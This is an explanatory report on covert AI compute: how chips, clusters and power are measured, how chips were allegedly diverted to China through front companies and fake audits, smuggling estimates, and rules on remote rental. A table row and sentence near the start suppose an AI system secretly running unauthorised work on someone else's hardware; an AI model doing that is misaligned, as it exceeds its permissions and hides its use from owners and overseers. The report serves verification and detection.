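# Covert accumulation of computing power and network capacity for AI development, and how it can be detected

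## What covert compute is and what AI development requires

Training an advanced AI system takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which requires specialised processors, electricity to run them and fast network links to join them. People in the field call this capacity "compute". Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) own about two-thirds of the world's supply, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Governments are interested in compute because it is the ingredient of AI they have the best chance of tracking. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, need huge computing resources, and that because these resources are physical, outsiders can monitor them more easily than data or algorithms.

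Covert compute means AI chips whose existence, location, owner or use someone hides from an authority or rival that wants to know it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a narrower term, "hidden capacity", for existing chips that remain outside the monitoring regime of an international agreement. Such agreements are still proposals, whereas export controls on AI chips are already in force, so the wider definition better fits current cases.

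### Existence, location, owner and use

It helps to keep these four apart, because evidence that settles one of them often leaves the others open.

The existence of AI chips is the hardest thing to hide about them. Nearly all leading-edge AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains, and Huawei's separate production chain in China accounted for only about 6% of chips in 2025. Outside counts are still imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database builds its totals from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two, which is too wide to reveal a few tens of thousands of unrecorded chips.

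Outsiders know much less about where AI compute is located. Epoch AI's map of data centres covered an estimated 15% of the world's total in November 2025. By September 2026 it covered 44%, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. More than half was still unmapped, most of it presumably in ordinary facilities that nobody had yet looked for.

Ownership is better documented. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones.

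Owning chips is different from using them, since the firms that develop AI mostly rent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database lists rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, and on that basis OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. Estimates of use are very uncertain even for well-known companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind was using between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents (a unit explained below) at the end of 2025.

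Who hides what depends on who is looking.

| Who hides compute | From whom | What they mainly hide |
|---|---|---|
| A state | A treaty partner or a rival state | A data centre's existence or location, or a forbidden use of a known one |
| A company | A regulator | Use, such as the size of a training run |
| A buyer | An export authority | The chips' final owner and location |
| A criminal | The hardware's owner | Use, through access the owner never granted |
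| An AI system | The hardware's owner | Use, by running work that nobody authorised |

The state is the most capable adversary here, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) offers proposals designed to counter it. The paper treats finding chips and verifying what known chips are doing as separate goals, and says the second will probably be difficult. Buyers usually rely on diversion, sending goods sold for a permitted destination or user to a forbidden one. Criminals and AI systems don't need to buy or move chips, because they can use chips that someone else owns. The owner then knows that the chips exist and where they are, but not what they are really running.

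### Chips, clusters and units

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known examples. They perform far more simple multiplications and additions in parallel than an ordinary computer processor can. The H100, which Nvidia released in 2022 at about $34,000, became the standard reference chip.

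To train a model, chips process a vast body of text or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. The difference matters for concealment because an actor who already has a trained model, such as one its developer published openly, can skip the expense of training and needs chips only for inference. Inference still takes a lot of compute for a company with many customers. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and the other half to research and training.

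FLOP is the total number of arithmetic operations performed, while FLOP/s is the number performed per second. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a cluster in FLOP/s. A compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a rule applies, can use either unit.

A cluster is a group of AI chips linked so that they can work on one task. The links matter most in training. Each chip computes its own share of the adjustments to the model, and the chips must combine their results before the next step. This cycle repeats for weeks, and slow links leave chips idle. Inference can use slower links, since much of what leaves the machine is text. Scher and Thiergart propose a safeguard based on this difference. Chips would be placed in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still serve users but could not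 usefully join a large training run.

The power and cooling a site needs depend on how many chips it runs. An AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven, and turns nearly all of it into heat that the building must remove. The cooling equipment is usually outside or on the roof, where it is visible in satellite images.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would provide the same capacity. Epoch AI calculates this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. The unit is based on rated specifications and leaves out memory and the speed of communication between chips, which matter a good deal for inference. Epoch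 AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A hidden stock of new chips could therefore provide more inference capacity than its H100e figure suggests.

### From chips to training runs and megawatts

Suppose that someone runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days. Each can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Real training keeps chips at only part of their peak speed, because they wait for data and for each other; 40% is a reasonable assumption. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds. The total is then

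10,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 s ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is somewhat more than the usual estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It is also about three times 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the authorities, according to the forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*. Halving the precision of the number format roughly doubles a chip's throughput, so a developer able to train with 8-bit numbers could get nearly twice as much computation from the same hardware.

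The power estimate is less exact. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, so 10,000 of them would need 7 MW, before counting servers, network equipment and cooling. Epoch AI puts the whole facility at roughly twice the chips' rating, or 14 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100e with 10 MW, while another Epoch AI analysis uses a multiplier of 2.5, which would give 17.5 MW. For a reasonably efficient site, 10 to 15 MW is a fair range. The chips alone would cost $340 million at the H100's release price, which many states and large companies could afford but very few criminals could.

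Ten times as many chips, or 100,000 H100s, would perform 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the same 90 days, draw about 100 to 150 MW and cost $3.4 billion, excluding buildings.

However, the power needed for a given amount of compute is falling. Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of leading chips doubles about every 2.7 years. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs 14 MW, but chips twice as efficient would do the same work with about 7 MW. This matters for detection because satellite surveillance may start to fail below about 10 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

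### How these sizes compare with what exists

The largest known AI data centre by computing capacity is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which Epoch AI puts at 1,112,000 H100e. The largest by power is Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana. Its computing equipment draws 1,037 MW but provides only 818,000 H100e because it uses a different make of chip.

| Cluster | Training compute in 90 days at 40% utilisation | Power for the whole facility | Share of Colossus 2's capacity |
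|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10–15 MW | 0.9% |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 100–150 MW | 9% |
| Colossus 2 | 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 1,100–1,400 MW | 100% |

(The power figure for Colossus 2 adds to its 946 MW of computing equipment the 20 to 50% that Epoch AI allows for cooling and other overheads.)

Two years ago, the cluster in the middle row would have been the world's most powerful AI data centre. Colossus 1, the older SpaceXAI site, set the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100e, and Epoch AI estimates that the record has doubled every seven months since. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 500 systems, which includes a system only if it had at least 1% of the leader's performance when it began operating. A cluster of 10,000 H100s that started up today would have slightly less than 1% of Colossus 2's performance, so it would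 be excluded.

A covert cluster of 100,000 H100s would matter more in a country with less compute. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has a capacity of about 78,000 H100e, or about 7% of Colossus 2's. In China, the covert cluster would be larger than Horinger and would be a major national asset.

By the last quarter of 2025, the five biggest designers had delivered about 20 million AI chips, counting both old and new models, according to Epoch AI. Many of those were weaker than an H100, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in early 2026, puts the total at a little more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the world stock has grown at the same pace, it is now around 40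 million H100e, though that is an extrapolation.

A stock of 10,000 H100s is about one part in 1,500 of even the older total, and 100,000 is less than one per cent. No audit of worldwide sales could reveal a gap that small. Investigators have a better chance of finding the building, its electricity supply, or the paperwork for several hundred million dollars' worth of chips, because these do not shrink as the rest of the industry grows.

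### Commercial secrecy and unlawful concealment

Much compute is obscure for reasons unrelated to evasion. Companies keep customers, prices and building plans secret from competitors, and the law generally lets them. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry on a Nebraska site with an estimated 199,000 H100e, names Google DeepMind as the user but marks the attribution "speculative". 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that arrangements between AI companies and cloud providers at particular sites are sometimes secret, and that many data centres under 100 MW may be too obscure to find. Clusters of 10,000 H100s, and even clusters several times that size, fall below 100 MW.

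The information companies publish is not always accurate either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements with satellite images for Colossus and for a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and finds inconsistencies at both. Public information about China has larger gaps. The Federal Reserve (2026) presents its figures for Chinese AI computing capacity as lower bounds, citing limited coverage and the generally opaque nature of the country's computing infrastructure.

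Concealing compute is unlawful when the holder withholds or falsifies information that someone else has a right to. A cloud company can lawfully decline to tell a journalist who rents its chips, but it breaks the law if it gives a regulator a false answer to a question it is legally obliged to answer. A buyer who names a false end user on an export declaration also breaks the law. A government that hides a military data centre from a rival has covert compute, but it violates nothing unless it has signed an agreement to disclose.

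Absence from a public map is weak evidence of wrongdoing. More than half of the world's compute was still unmapped in September 2026, so the great majority of unlisted facilities are probably legitimate, and an investigator who treated each one as a suspect would waste nearly all of their effort. The detection rate, the share of hidden activity that investigators discover, is also hard to estimate because nobody knows how much of the unmapped compute is deliberately hidden. Confidential reporting would reduce this problem. The operator of a declared facility, a data centre reported to a monitoring authority, could keep its customers' names from competitors and the press while disclosing them to the authority, which could then spend its time on undeclared sites.

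## Diverting chips through front companies and resellers

Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese buyer without a licence can still get them if a company in another country orders them under its own name and sends them on. The sale looks lawful to the seller, and the shipment to that company leaves the same invoices, shipping papers and serial numbers as any other, so the company only has to hide the shipment to China.

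The largest known case involves Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged two of its employees and an outside broker with conspiring to send its servers to China. On 8 December 2026, they unsealed an updated indictment that added a Chinese businessman and named Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The broker has pleaded guilty. No court has tried the allegations below about the other defendants and Megaspeed.

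### A shipment and its records

| Stage | Record | Who could notice a discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Sales to server makers and distributors | Nvidia, if chips turn up where it sold none |
| Server maker | Purchase order, named end user, serial numbers | Compliance staff, if orders outgrow the customer's business |
| Intermediary | Leases, electricity contracts, installed machines | Auditors, export inspectors, landlords, utilities |
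| Third country | Import and export declarations | Customs officers, if more comes in than stays |
| End user | Tenders, contracts, advertisements | Researchers and journalists who follow the Chinese market |

According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips to distributors and server makers rather than to the companies that will run them, so its sales records often stop at a firm like Super Micro. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified under oath to a Senate committee in December 2026 that diversion was hard to control because it probably happened at the level of Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). The argument is convenient for Nvidia, but the way it sells chips partly supports it. Very large orders are an exception. One broker's $120 million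 order was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff, according to press reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

The server maker knows more about the customer. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the manufacturer, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office. Prosecutors allege that the two men had executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", order servers as if for the firm's own use. The firm bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Neither the defendants nor the manufacturer ever held a licence to send the servers to China.

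As Company-1's purchases grew, compliance staff held shipments and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which closely examines the March indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. An Associated Press report in Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026) adds that Liaw pressed staff who had raised concerns to "speed up their compliance review". If this is true, the compliance checks failed because the people evading them outranked the staff running them. An outside authority reviewing the same orders and end-user statements would not have answered to those people.

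Anyone who buys servers also needs somewhere to run them. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 did not have the capacity to store or use what it bought, and that Chang helped produce false leases to hide this. Epoch AI puts the purchases at some 80,000 chips, about half of them B200s, which are newer and faster than the H100. At 700 to 1,000 watts each, the chips alone would need 56 to 80 MW, and the whole facility roughly double that. An electricity supply of more than 100 MW is harder to fake than a lease, and an auditor who called the utility would probably have learned that Company-1 didn't have one.

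Prosecutors say that the defendants in the Super Micro case staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of machines that had already gone to China. They allegedly placed some in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025, and used some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department check that December. Gregory Allen, in written testimony to the House science committee, cites a 2024 press investigation in which smugglers copied serial numbers onto other machines after hearing of an inspection. Matching labels to a list is therefore weak evidence that the original machines are still there. Inspectors would learn more by arriving unannounced and switching the machines on. In the Super Micro case, surveillance cameras provided better evidence by filming two men preparing the replicas.

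The servers typically travelled from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia, where a logistics company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. Import records along such a route can be accurate, because the goods do arrive. The diversion happens on the onward leg, which no single country can see in full. In early 2025, Singapore opened a fraud case over servers that had gone to Malaysia. Its home affairs minister said he did not know whether they had stayed there, and Singapore asked Malaysia and the United States for information, as Fortune (2025) reported. Within weeks, Malaysia's trade minister said Washington had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025).

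Little of this onward traffic appears in public trade data. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went on from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, about half a per cent of what Company-1 allegedly bought.

The trade is almost open inside China, since selling these chips breaks no Chinese law. C4ADS found at least 56 restricted chips in the procurement records of universities and research institutes over about six months. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counted 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. The Financial Times, in a report reposted online as *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled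 to China after Trump export controls*, found traders advertising on Chinese social media and saw pictures of servers with the logos of Super Micro, Dell and Asus. All three companies said they complied strictly with export controls, and the newspaper did not suggest that they knew of the sales. Such evidence can show that chips reached China, but it seldom identifies the route they took.

### Pleas and replies

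Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, the broker, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea makes it much more likely that a diversion scheme existed, but it doesn't prove anyone else's guilt. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*) and is awaiting trial. Chang and Shuwei "Sam" Shao, the businessman whom prosecutors added to the case in December, are fugitives. The Associated Press could not determine whether Shao had a lawyer who could comment.

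Super Micro is not a defendant. It says it is cooperating with the investigation and that the alleged conduct broke its rules. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote to stakeholders that the men had deceived the company too, and its independent directors have opened their own investigation.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents out Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Indonesia. Its customers include the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which US rules allow as long as the chips stay outside China. Megaspeed came under suspicion because it had imported more chips than Nvidia counted at its sites. According to Thairath Online, Bloomberg used customs data from the two countries to show that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, containing about 136,000 chips. Nvidia's catalogue of the machines at Megaspeed's sites came to the equivalent of about 86,000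 chips. Storage, transit and lawful resale might explain some of the difference of about 50,000, but nobody has shown publicly where those chips are.

An earlier sign came in late 2024, when US inspectors visiting a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia reportedly found servers still sealed in their crates, according to another article in Tom's Hardware. This was odd because the business earns money only when its chips are running.

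Megaspeed denies any diversion. *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) reports a December 2025 statement in which the company said that the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia said the claims had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked". In December 2026 Jensen Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia still had no evidence of diversion, but promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. He has also acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, a former head of Megaspeed who is not related to him, so an inspection by someone other than Nvidia would carry more weight. Prosecutors have not accused either of them of wrongdoing.

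The superseding indictment connects the two companies by alleging that Shao, Liaw and Chang diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Shao allegedly used his own companies as a front for the orders and coordinated the shipments to China.

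Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in February 2025. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), citing the indictment, reports that Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, with Megaspeed as the real buyer. At eight chips per server, a common configuration, that would be about 8,000 chips. A hold on one company does not stop the same buyer from ordering through another unless someone checks who owns and pays for the new customer. In Megaspeed's case, C4ADS describes a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

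### Estimating how many chips reached China

Known cases account for only part of the smuggling. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's total compute and about 3% of the world's. Near the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

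The estimate has two parts, one for chips leaving the lawful supply chain and one for chips reaching buyers in China. A smuggled chip must do both, so the two parts should produce roughly the same total from different evidence. Both use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every uncertain input, computes a total, and repeats this many times to get a range.

The diversion half of Epoch AI's estimate starts from cases in indictments and press investigations, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI first discounts this total for doubt about individual cases, assuming that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips went to China. It then discounts for inaccurate reporting, using a median accuracy of 80%, and scales the result up for undetected cases, using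 a median detection rate of about 25%. That rate is based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which give rates of 25% and 33%. The median result is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 H100e on the list and Megaspeed for about 111,000, together nearly nine-tenths of the total. When the estimate appeared, the two looked like separate supply lines. The December indictment alleges that Megaspeed also obtained Super Micro servers through other companies, so the two entries may overlap, or some purchases may be missing from both.

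The resale half multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. The 90% range for vendors is 38 to 150 in 2024 and widens to 20 to 200 in 2025 because reporters published fewer counts. Each vendor sells from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI allows for higher sales from April to July 2025, when Washington had blocked the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and the Financial Times reported over $1 billion in smuggled chips. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI assumes that vendors handle about 82% of the chips and scales up the total to include the rest. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

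The model combines the halves by averaging a draw from each, with more weight on diversion because indictments give specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is above the midpoint of 530,000 and 700,000 because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging spreads the influence of that tail over more of the results. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only to the extent that the halves' errors are independent. The halves share several cases, and some of the chips that reporters saw for sale may be the same ones that prosecutors say left through Company-1, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

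There are two other public estimates.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 | 90% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 chips | – | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100e | 312,000 H100e | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100e | 480,000 H100e | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million |

(Medians for separate years need not add up to the median for the whole period.)

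CNAS modelled two diversion routes. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers, and in the other, real cloud companies buy in bulk and pass some of the chips on. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were diverted in 2024. As a cross-check, it used marketplace listings to estimate a stock of about 100,000 H100s, although it calls the listings data patchy and likely unreliable.

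The ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* took the CNAS figure for 2024, counted each chip as one H100e, and ran a similar model for 2025. Epoch AI gets a higher total mainly because it assumes the chips were newer. It estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or newer B300s, and a B200 has about 2.5 times the capacity of an H100.

The three estimates agree fairly well, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because they share sources. ChinaTalk builds directly on CNAS, and the resale half of the Epoch AI model also takes its structure and some of its inputs from CNAS. All three depend on a handful of press investigations, and a single case can change them substantially. News of the Super Micro charges raised the ChinaTalk median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 H100e.

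Smuggled chips' share of China's compute depends on whether the total includes chips in other countries that Chinese companies can access remotely. ChinaTalk estimates the total at 2.8 million H100e, including about a million abroad, and smuggled chips make up 16% of it. Without the chips abroad, the smuggled share is 25%, closer to the third that Epoch AI reports.

### How much depends on the detection rate

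The intervals are so wide because the estimated total depends on the detection rate, the share of diverted chips that investigators have discovered. If all the known allegations are true, the total is 282,000 H100e divided by that rate.

| Assumed detection rate | Calculation | Total smuggled | Still undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 282,000 ÷ 0.10 | 2.8 million H100e | 2.5 million |
| 25% | 282,000 ÷ 0.25 | 1.1 million H100e | 850,000 |
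| 80% | 282,000 ÷ 0.80 | 350,000 H100e | 70,000 |

The same evidence supports totals that differ by a factor of eight, and the undiscovered part differs by a factor of 36.

This is cruder than Epoch AI's method because it takes every allegation at face value and ignores the evidence from resale. At a 25% detection rate it gives 1.1 million, about twice the diversion model's 530,000. The discounts explain most of the difference. Taking the midpoint of the assumptions for Super Micro and Megaspeed reduces the 282,000 to about 190,000, and applying an 80% accuracy rate reduces that to about 150,000. Dividing by 0.25 then gives a little over 600,000. The remaining gap presumably comes from drawing from whole distributions instead of using midpoints.

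Using a single detection rate also oversimplifies. Investigators who catch a repeat offender can reconstruct earlier deals from the records, so one case may expose years of smuggling. Epoch AI therefore assumes a higher detection rate than for some other kinds of smuggling. Large schemes may also be easier to find than small ones. If so, the undetected smuggling is mostly small consignments, and extrapolating from two very large cases overstates its volume.

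Other evidence casts some doubt on the 10% row. The ChinaTalk estimate includes 2.4 million H100e of legal, domestic and remotely accessible compute. Another 2.8 million would bring China to 5.2 million, above the 4.8 million upper end of that estimate's 90% range. A separate ChinaTalk analysis, based on the needs of China's AI models, put China's total at about 2.8 million. These figures are too rough to distinguish between 25% and 80%, and Epoch AI also says the evidence is inconclusive.

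### Prices

Smuggled chips cost more than lawful ones, but not prohibitively more. Epoch AI puts resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Its list includes three large deals for chips of roughly H100 class: about 2,000 for $103 million, 2,400 for $120 million and 4,800 for $230 million. That is $48,000 to $52,000 per chip, though at least the $120 million deal was for complete servers. The two deals with a known original price had markups of about 106% and 28%.

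In 2024 some sellers advertised cheaper eight-chip servers, at $300,000 or $37,500 per chip, and the premium was falling as supply improved, according to Tom's Hardware's *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions*. Arpu's *US Export Controls Fail to Stop Flow of Nvidia AI Chips* reports that in 2025 an eight-chip server with Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell generation that includes the B200, could sell for over $600,000.

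At $50,000 each, 10,000 H100s would cost $500 million, compared with $340 million at the release price. The extra $160 million might deter a start-up, but it would hardly deter a state or a large technology company that had no lawful way to buy the chips. The premium also funds more smuggling. CNAS calculates that the likely profits from three reported cases were more than double the annual export-enforcement budget of the Commerce Department bureau that administers the controls.

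### Delay

Enforcement has been slow even after someone warned of a problem. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of Super Micro servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but they did not bring charges until ten months later.

The Megaspeed case took longer, beginning with a Commerce Department investigation in late 2024. The New York Times reported that the inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in (described in Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Bloomberg found that the company imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after that (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Some of those chips may have come from earlier orders or other suppliers. US authorities confirmed a criminal investigation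 only in November 2026 (Evertiq, 2026, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*), and the first formal allegation followed in December.

Two years is long enough for eight 90-day training runs. Prosecution may deter the next smuggler and expose old shipments, but it cannot undo computation that has already taken place. However, if the largest AI data centre continues to double in capacity every seven months, it will grow about elevenfold in two years, and a hidden cluster that does not expand will soon fall far behind.

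### From smuggled chips to a usable cluster

A total of 660,000 H100e doesn't mean anyone in China has a hidden cluster of that size. Much of the trade reporters have seen is small. Semafor recounts that one student carried six chips through Singapore customs for $600. In 2024 it judged the smuggled quantities too small for a technology giant, though enough for a start-up or a research institute. A vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 would take about 40 orders, possibly of different models, and each additional seller might talk to a journalist or an investigator.

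Getting technical support is another obstacle. Nvidia says buyers of such equipment need continuing service, which anonymous traders cannot provide. ChinaTalk therefore questions how much of the smuggled compute is usable in large clusters, but adds that engineers outside Nvidia may be able to fix the problems. That seems plausible for a big company with experienced staff, but much less so for a small laboratory.

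The alleged Super Micro traffic was much larger. If the $510 million shipment had the same mix of chips as the rest of Company-1's purchases, it contained about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100e. That is nearly three times the capacity of a 10,000-H100 cluster, and it came from a single manufacturer in about three weeks. All of Company-1's purchases would come to 141,000 H100e, well above Huawei's 78,000 H100e site at Horinger. But prosecutors describe several brokers between Company-1 and the buyers in China, so the servers may have gone to many sites. Investigators need to know how many chips reached any one buyer to judge whether smuggling has produced a hidden cluster, and none of the three estimates gives that number.

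## Using computing power that belongs to someone else

A Chinese company can get access to Nvidia's best chips without smuggling them by renting them in Malaysia or Indonesia, as Alibaba has from Megaspeed. Until November 2026, US law generally allowed this at any scale. Rented chips stay where their owner says they are, in a building whose operator may have nothing to hide, but it can be unclear who is using them and for what. The same uncertainty arises when a developer splits one large job across several providers, or when a thief runs programs on other people's machines.

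### Renting

Under a cloud contract, the owner installs and maintains the chips, and the customer signs and pays. Someone else may be using the chips, because a customer can resell its capacity or sign on behalf of a parent company in another country. Another firm often owns the building. Shah and Feldman (2026) report in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that facilities where several companies lease space side by side make up over 90% of the world's public data centres and about a fifth of its computing capacity. Landlords rarely advertise who their tenants are. Even after checking every serial number in such a building, an inspector could still not know whose model the chips were training.

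How much the owner sees depends on which service it sells. Under "infrastructure as a service", the customer rents bare machines and installs its own software, so the owner sees hours of use, electricity and network traffic but not the model. Under "platform as a service", the owner also manages the training tools. Under "software as a service", the customer only uses a finished program, such as a chatbot. Legislators disagree about which of these services a law on remote access should cover.

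In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, advised that its regulations did not apply to selling computing capacity over a network. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) describes how data centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East built a business on that reading, renting chips to customers who could not have imported them. Some limits did apply; for example, Americans who supported certain activities could need a licence. In guidance issued in May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that chips destined for a company with a Chinese parent needed a licence anywhere in the world, but it did not order legitimate data-centre operators to stop their existing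 activities.

*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calculates that if Chinese companies rent 670,000 H100e, as reports suggest, this adds about 60% to China's advanced AI compute. The increase would be 37% using ChinaTalk's larger count of the chips inside China, about 1.8 million H100e. Renting would have supplied about as much compute as smuggling, for which Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100e.

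A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says its purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers chips that a data centre already has and later switches to such customers, but it does not define remote access as an export.

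"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

About 300 B200s would also reach the limit. A cluster of 760 H100s needs only about 1 MW and, at 40% utilisation, would take a little over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's notification threshold. Under the rule, Chinese customers can therefore rent enough computing power at any one site for research and small models, but not for a competitive training run.

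| Remote use by a company with a Chinese parent | Position under the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|
| Foreign data centre providing up to 12 million TPP | No licence needed under this rule |
| Foreign data centre providing more | Licence needed |
| Service above the limit that began before the rule | Operator has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence |
| Recommendation systems for online shops and social media | Exempt |
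| Data centre inside the United States | Apparently outside the rule, since the chips are not exported |

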